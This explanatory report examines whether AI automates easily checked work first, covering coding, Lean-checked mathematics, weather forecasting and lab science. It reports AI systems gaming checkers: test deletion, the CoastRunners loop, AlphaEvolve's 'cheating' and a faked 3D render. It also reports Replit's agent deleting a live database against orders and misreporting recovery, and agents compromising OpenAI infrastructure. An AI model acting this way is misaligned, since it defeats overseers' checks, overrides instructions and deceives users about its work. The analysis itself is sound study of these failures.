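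A good checker was not enough by itself. When the team asked for small examples of a certain kind of mathematical set, AlphaEvolve's results fell short of the best known. The team ran it again with the same scoring but mentioned in the prompt that a better size was possible, and it soon improved and eventually matched that size. AlphaEvolve also did much better when its users were experts on the problem.

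Writing the evaluator can be a large job too. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev's team may have been faster because it took its problems from the literature, where other mathematicians had already stated precisely what counts as an improvement. When nobody has done that, the work of checking comes at the start of the project.

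### Producing can be easier than checking

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the idea that checking is generally easier than producing. He traces this intuition to NP, a class of computer science problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many of them seem very hard to solve, so people who work on them get used to checking being the easy part. But these problems are in the class because their solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general.

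Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

A commenter on the post argues that this hardly matters when delegating work, because a customer can refuse anything that is too hard to check. For example, a customer who wants a program that stops can reject one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answers that this approach fails if the producer is trying to fool the customer, and that checking is also hard whenever it has to rule out every possible flaw. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

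Both sides can be right about software, because some of its properties are easier to check than others. Wei's example of easy checking is a website like Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to build, though any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth points out that writing secure software is easier than verifying that it is secure. A visitor can see that photos upload, but not whether a stranger could steal the passwords.

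His critic's best response is that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once pointed out, so one AI could search for flaws in another's work and people could check what it finds. This would help a lot, but another commenter notes that fixing each reported flaw never establishes that none remain. The critic's response is therefore enough for tasks that tolerate a few remaining errors, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's objection for low-tolerance tasks.

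None of this contradicts verifier's law, which applies only to tasks that are easy to verify. But it does mean there may be far fewer such tasks than the everyday examples suggest.

### When training rewards cheating

Training a model against a checker reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including tricks, so Wentworth's deceptive producer is relevant even to an AI that is merely unreliable.

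Random mistakes by a checker slow training down without changing its direction. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in twenty, wrong answers get an average reward of 0.05 and right ones get 1, so training still favours right answers. A loophole is much worse because the model can use it repeatedly. Suppose a coding model fixes a bug in 10% of its honest attempts, but passes the check 90% of the time when it deletes the test that detects the bug. Honest attempts then get an average reward of 0.1 and deleting the test gets 0.9, so training makes the model delete more tests.

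*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers used those points as the reward. The trained program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

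AlphaEvolve also exploits weak checkers, even though its language model isn't learning. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". For example, an evaluator may check that a function is never negative by testing it only at a set of points, and the search can then settle on a function that dips below zero between them. Mathematicians notice such flaws because they study the result afterwards, but a company that trains a model on millions of automatically scored attempts can look at only a small fraction of them.

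Gaming also makes checks less reliable after deployment. If a deployer relies on tests like those used in the model's training, the model has had practice at passing them, so a larger share of its errors will pass than if it had never seen such tests. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other public models fits this pattern, though METR tested the finished model and not how training had shaped it.

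### Progress without an automatic checker

The economist Daron Acemoglu based a forecast on much the same idea as Wei's. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) separates easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones, where good decisions depend heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI could profitably take over, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. Allowing for hard-to-learn tasks, where he expected smaller savings, brought the estimate below 0.53%.

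His ten-year productivity estimate runs until the mid-2030s, so it is too early to judge. But it relies on measurements of early chatbots, and AI has since improved quickly at some work that has no automatic checker.

The clearest evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) considered automatic grading infeasible because a grader has to open unusual files in the right software and judge them as a client would. Detailed scoring guides didn't work well either, since a design can meet every listed requirement and still look amateurish. Instead, trained people compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable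 client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Such a large rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI learns slowly where no program can score its work.

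Better models were only part of the July improvement. The agents also had a second AI that reviewed each piece of work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. An AI reviewer that passes too much bad work to do the final grading can still help find things to fix.

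The Center for AI Safety also found that AI couldn't replace the human judges. Automatic judges tuned on older models scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as people did. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 handed in a faked picture of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D file and inspected the object's shape could tell. A developer who used such a judge in training would reward the model for faking its work.

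The Remote Labor Index is a weaker counterexample to Wei and Acemoglu than the scores suggest. Its human judges agree more than 94% of the time, so the projects largely meet the conditions of agreed truth and low noise, and mainly fail those of speed and scale. The index also excludes work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. Skills that models learn from checkable work, such as writing code and following detailed instructions, probably carry over to many of the projects. The index shows that AI can improve quickly when checking is slow and expensive, but it contains little work on which experts would disagree.

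Results from ordinary office work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Verifier's law would predict this result, though the tasks come from a single small organisation.

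### Separating skill from tolerance

Easy checking both improves the AI and lowers the break-even rate, so a checkable task will tend to be automated early even if only one of these effects is large. Which effect is responsible matters for forecasts, because a better checker in the workplace would bring automation forward if low tolerance for errors is holding it back, but would do little if the AI can't do the task.

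Some tasks are easy to check in training but not in use. Developers can score a weather model in seconds on thousands of past days, because they know what the weather turned out to be. A ship's captain who has to decide whether to sail tomorrow can't check the forecast until it is too late. If AI takes over tasks like this early, the reason is more likely to be its greater skill than users' ability to catch its mistakes.

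For other tasks, the user can check the result easily but developers have little to train AI on. A couple can tell at a glance whether they like a colour scheme for their living room, but tastes differ too much for anyone to write an answer key. If AI takes over such tasks early, users' ability to check the results is a larger part of the explanation.

Comparing one model across different settings also helps, because its skill stays the same. If programmers let a model write code unsupervised for prototypes but not for pacemakers, and the coding is equally difficult, the model's training can't explain the difference.

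## Was software automated early because code is easy to check?

Programming is the most obvious evidence for the idea that AI takes over error-tolerant work first. Programmers can test their work quickly and undo most mistakes, and AI now writes most of the new code at several leading technology companies. But programming is also unusual in other ways, such as how much code is online for AI to learn from, so its early automation could have several causes.

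### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Google generates 75% of its new code with AI, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped typing code altogether. An OpenAI team built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any of it by hand, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account.

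Programmers elsewhere use AI almost as much. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Developers in the survey said that AI wrote 47% of their code, a share that Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts at 65%. In the JetBrains survey, 90% of developers used coding agents every week. On GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, programmers propose changes to shared code through *pull requests*, which somebody can review before accepting them. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

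These shares aren't comparable. Google reported 25% when Anthropic's figure was still in the low single digits, more likely because the two companies were counting different things than because Google's programmers were that far ahead. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that Sonar's 2025 figure of 42% included code that AI had only "significantly assisted", and that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Still, every series rises steeply, and a reasonable guess is that AI will be writing about half of new code at the end of 2026.

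Agents can also finish much longer jobs now. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take about 12 hours, though only half the time and on METR's tidy test tasks. Agents need more help from people on real work. At OpenAI, the research staff's agents together put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its engineers' most open-ended coding jobs in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged the results.

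### How code scores on the three properties

Code is easy to check because much of the checking can be automated. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, catches many mistakes within seconds. Programmers also write tests that run the code on examples and compare the results with the right answers. An AI agent can run the same compiler and tests, fix what fails, and try again before anyone looks at its work.

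Most coding mistakes are also easy to undo, because teams use *version control*, software that records every change to a project. If a change causes trouble, one command brings back the previous version.

The value of a success varies much more, from a nicer button to a fix that saves a product. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Many smaller jobs are worth doing only because AI makes them cheap. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that they would otherwise not have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. For these jobs, the AI only has to be better than nothing, rather than better than a programmer, so the required success rate is much lower, as it was for the restaurant's opening hours.

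### What tests miss

A code change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any careful programmer. METR (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source projects. The benchmark's automatic grader runs each project's tests to decide whether the AI has fixed the bug.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of these changes had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the AI scores for the maintainers' strictness. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers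 would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

We can use this to estimate the tests' false-pass rate. The five models attempted 95 tasks each, and 56% of the attempts passed. If half of the passing attempts were unacceptable, the tests let through roughly four in ten of all the unacceptable ones, compared with one in twenty for the waiter who checked translations in the earlier example. In a small check, METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix on only one of 27 issues.

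These false passes often did only modest harm. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but many were only wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and revise. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and later ones probably do better. By mid-2026 many of Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code about as good as their own, after rating it worse in late 2025.

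Security holes are a more serious kind of false pass, because the program works normally until somebody attacks it. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that the share of AI-generated code passing its security checks stayed at 56% (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). An average over so many models could hide progress by the best ones, but the contrast with SWE-bench is still large. The best score there rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a single year and has since come close to the maximum.

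Tests also miss poor design. Constantin (2026), *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, describes a study by the vendor DesignVerse which found that, on old systems, coding agents used a firm's own existing code less than 60% of the time. If an agent writes a second version of something the firm already has, both versions may pass their tests. The problem comes later, when a programmer corrects a mistake in one version without knowing about the other.

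### What version control cannot undo

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Version control protects code but doesn't automatically protect the data a running program has collected. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could.

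Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake by the same model does much less damage. A company can often add this kind of protection in days, while a model that never makes the mistake could be years away.

OpenAI had a much larger failure in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it uses for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Restoring an earlier version of the code wouldn't have been enough, because after a break-in the owner no longer knows which machines and passwords are safe.

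Both failures came from agents that could act directly on live systems. When an agent only proposes code, someone has time to stop a mistake. As agents get more freedom to run commands, more of programming loses the protection that made it error-tolerant.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

In the best-known trial, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026). The trial is now mostly of historical interest.

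METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. This time the ten developers who had been in the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, gives speed-ups of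 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer, using assumptions that its author chose to favour large effects.

People's own estimates are higher, though METR has found them unreliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent said the company's best model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

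The share of developers who say that AI saves them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to a survey by the software company Atlassian described in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The fall is surprising because the models improved over that year. Perhaps developers have stopped counting savings that they now take for granted. They may also be spending more time dealing with what the agents produce, since engineering leaders in the same survey report spending more time than developers do on managing and correcting AI output.

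### Human review as the new limit

Writing code is only part of producing software, so speeding it up helps only until another part becomes the slowest. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. The report is somewhat more credible because it runs against the company's interest in advertising how much faster its tools make people.

By GitHub's figures, agents drafted about 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. Together with the shares above, this implies that the total number of pull requests grew about two and a half times in six months. The number of people who can judge them can't have grown nearly as fast.

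If an engineer used to spend a quarter of the day reviewing code and the rest writing it, handing all the writing to agents would let the engineer review four times as much code with the same care. Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so under this assumption each line gets at most half as much human attention as before.

Surveys also suggest that review is falling behind. Sonar reports that 76% of developers can't verify AI code fast enough, though it sells tools for checking code and so benefits if people think checking is in crisis. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a JetBrains report that describes pressure on reviewers. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) covers a study with that finding, in which verification "has not kept pace".

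The AI companies have responded by adding AI reviewers. In late 2025 staff at OpenAI said that its coding agent, Codex, was reviewing every internal pull request, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, the economist Christian Catalini warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both systems share the same assumptions.

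Many companies release code even when they don't have enough people to check it, which suggests that tolerance for error isn't all that matters. A hidden flaw costs a company nothing until somebody finds it, and the customers whose data leaks may then bear much of the harm.

### From prototypes to pacemakers

The hypothesis makes a clearer prediction within software, where the same models do every task. The table lists four kinds of programming from most to least tolerant of unreliable AI.

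| Task | Checking | Undoing an error | Evidence of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Run it and look | Throw it away | Strong, and early |
| Internal tool | Colleagues notice most faults | Restore the old version | Strong |
| Database migration (moving live data to a new system or format) | Some errors surface weeks later | Restore a backup and lose newer data | Thin |
| Safety-critical control code | Long testing and certification | Often impossible | Very thin |

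The evidence for the first two rows is fairly good. In a story by the US broadcaster NPR that Michigan Public (2025) carried in October, when agents were much weaker, a developer named Voege called AI "great for writing little tools that you'll use once and then throw away" but had seen no evidence that it made him more efficient in the long run. NPR's interviews suggested that many software engineers had a similar experience. Within months, automation spread to production code at the leading companies. Anthropic's figures still show a small difference. Its leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, compared with 80% for production code. Gaps in how Anthropic attributes code to Claude could explain some of that difference.

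Database migrations are harder to classify. Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, with agents and engineers working together. But migrating code is much safer than migrating live data, because the old program is still there and engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. A database migration has that protection only if someone keeps a full copy of the old data and checks the new data against it.

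Published totals such as JetBrains' 47% don't help with safety-critical code, because they count flight software and phone games together. Aviation regulators judge flight software by a standard, DO-178C, that requires more evidence of testing the worse a failure would be. Even if AI drafted a lot of this code, programmers would still have to do most of the work of proving it safe. The predicted order may well be right, but nobody seems to have published figures that would confirm its second half.

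Developers' attitudes are more direct evidence that tolerance affects their choices. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked more than 14,000 people how far they trust AI's output at work. Of these, 48% trust it when they can easily verify the result, 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 7% trust it with important decisions too. So four in five say their trust depends on checking or the stakes, although what they use under a deadline can differ from what they trust.

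### Rival explanations

Programmers don't need a licence, which surely helped, since no law had to change before an agent could write a website. But the lack of a licence doesn't explain why automation started with code. Event planning, fundraising and most management don't require one either, and AI has taken over far less of that work.

The people who build AI are also programmers, so they know what a good coding tool should do, can test it on their own work the same day, and profit from every hour it saves. This probably explains much of why AI companies are ahead of other firms. It explains less convincingly why everyone else followed so quickly. Anthropic finds that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Staff at AI companies also plan projects and decide priorities,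 and they could automate that work too. But at OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal part of what agents produce, though plans are short and would use little text anyway.

Abundant training data is a stronger rival explanation. Public code gave models a head start, and their trouble with private, older systems in the DesignVerse study fits the idea that they do best on code like their training data. But data can't easily explain why models improved so much faster at fixing bugs than at security. Both skills draw on the same public code, the same companies work on both, and neither needs a licence. The clearest difference is that a test shows at once whether a bug is gone, while no quick test shows that a program is secure. Developers can therefore train models on millions of scored bug fixes, but they have no equally good score for security.

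That comparison supports the view that AI became good at code because code is easy to check. It gives weaker support to the claim that tolerance for error determined where people use AI, because companies release AI-written code even though much of it fails security checks.

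## Why has AI gone further in mathematics than in laboratory science?

Mathematical proofs can be tested quickly, unlike the security of a program. A *proof checker* is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In 2026 AI models settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof checker often gave people good reason to believe the result within days. Chemists and biologists use many of the same models but have not had a comparable run of discoveries in the laboratory.

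### How a proof checker works

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. A Lean file contains a statement written in precise code, followed by a proof. For example, the statement might be that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the proof represents the two numbers as 2m and 2n, and uses m + n as the number that doubles to give their sum. Lean then confirms that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n), which follows from a rule of arithmetic in its library. If the proof used m × n by mistake, no rule would justify the step and Lean would report an error there.

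Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A new proof can cite any of these theorems without proving it again.

A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, makes the final decision on whether to accept a proof. It checks only the steps, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careful, lucky or trying to cheat. Authors can leave a gap by typing "sorry" where a proof should go. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows this with a proof that 2 equals 2. Anyone relying on a Lean proof therefore needs to confirm that no gaps remain, which Lean can do automatically.

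### Why an AI that is nearly always wrong is still useful

Suppose an AI finds a correct proof of an open problem once in 10,000 attempts. If human referees accept one in twenty wrong proofs, about 499 of every 500 proofs they accept will be wrong. Mathematicians have long ignored most unsolicited proofs of famous conjectures for much the same reason. The proof checker Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, as long as the problem has been formally stated correctly, so it can pick out the one correct proof. If each attempt costs $10, including the check, and a solution is worth $1 million, the AI needs to succeed only once in 100,000 attempts to break even.

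Lean also helps partway through a proof. Long proofs consist of many smaller results, called *lemmas*. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 lemmas and the AI gets each one right 10% of the time. If Lean checks every lemma, the AI needs about 10,000 attempts. Without checks, even an AI that gets each lemma right 99.9% of the time would get all 1,000 right in only about 37% of its proofs. The 10,000 estimate assumes that the AI can eventually prove every lemma. If a lemma is false, Lean will reject every attempt, but those rejections don't show that the lemma is false.

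Until recently, this kind of checking took too much work for most mathematics, because people had to translate each proof into code by hand. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to translate. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI model had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. Mistakes in translating a proof do little harm because the faulty step normally fails the check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify ordinary research papers, with instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. By making proofs easier to check, AI has made mathematics more tolerant of AI errors.

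### How people checked the 2026 results

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for people to read. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at ten pages a day would take almost 70 years.

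*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. It followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on the Xena blog a week earlier: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean.

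A false pass is most likely when the statement proved in Lean doesn't match the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but other faulty statements can be easier to prove than the intended theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was a good case because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Mathlib. Other statements take far more reading to check. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relied on over 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib doesn't contain.

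Compiling takes computing power more than skill. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 parts of the Riemann proof compile. A separately written checker then accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

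Lean has bugs too, so it helps to use several checkers. Checkers written by different people are less likely to share a flaw, like the independent parts of an aircraft. AI models became very good at finding Lean's bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but still built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The community used this checker on the Riemann proof.

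Proofs written for people are much harder to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, that aimed to prove a more general version of the hypothesis. Torres reports that one expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, several readers using AI models had reported problems. AI can evidently help a great deal in finding errors in proofs written in ordinary prose, but if those readers had found none, nobody could have certified the draft the next day.

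Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, point for point, also matches it smoothly. In six papers dated December 4, the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match it continuously but not smoothly. A single exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one of them, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

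The Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper, and it doesn't cover that paper's argument or the further result that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the methods that the lead paper uses, joked that without a Lean proof the argument might be "nonsense". In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) invites mathematicians to have their AIs translate the argument into Lean. The conjecture is settled, but people and machines still have to check much of what the papers add.

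The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has been checked both by computer and by experts. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof but trusted it because it came with a Lean certificate and other experts had read and understood it. Four of those experts wrote an explanation for other researchers, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), with help from Anthropic's public models. They proved a slightly weaker result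 to make the main ideas clearer.

Some results have been checked only by people. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

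Careful readers are good at checking proofs, but checking takes a lot of work and they sometimes miss errors. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and three that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Among 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean check there is good evidence for the theorem but no evidence for the written argument.

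AI has gone further in mathematics partly because mathematics is wholly digital and developers can train models on huge numbers of problems with known answers. Lean has also helped, since without it experts would have needed years to find out which of the largest proofs were right. But Lean can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of OpenAI's October papers came without it.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

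A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't explain why or judge whether the theorem matters. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a proof checker. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years and was one of the first experts to read the paper, found it impossible to read without AI help and described its citations as often irrelevant and confusing (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

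Mathematicians are also running short of attention for new results. In late November Yupan Liu posted a proof that certain quantum protocols can do everything with two messages that they can do with more. In 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in the field, but Aaronson (2026) admits in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he almost forgot it within days. He expects that understanding the AI companies' proofs may take years. The delay matters because mathematicians usually get more from the ideas in a proof than from knowing that the theorem is true.

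STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to find its own way of checking for understanding. It received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, so submissions exceeded that range even with the rules. If only one member of the 99-person programme committee reads each paper, each member will have about 17 to read.

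STOC attributes the rules to AI tools that let people solve important problems without understanding them. Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use, and they must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them explains the work in person. STOC's video instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

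The organisers call the rules experiments, and the video may turn out to reward good speakers. But the choice of test shows that the committee was worried about authors who couldn't answer questions about correct proofs. It asked for evidence that a person understood the work, whereas a committee mainly worried about wrong proofs could have demanded Lean code.

### Weather: the check arrives within days

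Every weather forecast can be checked against the actual weather, at no cost and usually within a week, even though forecasting has no equivalent of Lean. AI forecasting has improved quickly under these conditions. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people an extra day to prepare.

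DeepMind's model also did well in the 2026 season. In forecasts made up to September 6, it predicted the paths of storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). The sample is small, since it covers only part of one season and errors in successive forecasts of the same storm are related.

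A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town has to act before anyone can know whether the forecast is right, so a forecasting model needs a much higher success rate than an AI whose proofs Lean can check. Forecasters can partly recover from long-range errors because they issue a new forecast every six hours and can correct the storm's predicted path before most people have to act. Human forecasters also still issue the official forecast, so AI is assisting them even when it is more accurate than they are.

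### Laboratories: the check takes months or years

In a laboratory, testing an idea usually costs much more than coming up with one. Suppose an animal test of a possible drug costs $100,000, and a candidate that passes is worth $2 million. If each candidate costs $1,000 to come up with, producing and testing candidates is profitable when more than 5.05% of them work. An AI that produced candidates for free would lower that threshold only to 5%. A laboratory therefore gains little from an AI that produces many more ideas of the same quality, whereas a mathematician who can check proofs with Lean gains a lot. Slow tests also limit learning from mistakes, since a laboratory whose experiments take a week gets only about 50 rounds a year.

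For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

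These are people's own estimates, and METR's trials with programmers are a reason to treat the hours saved with caution. The backlog figures are harder to dismiss, because a scientist probably knows whether the list of untested ideas is getting longer. But they don't show whether the extra ideas are any good, since a backlog also grows if AI fills it with hypotheses that aren't worth testing.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

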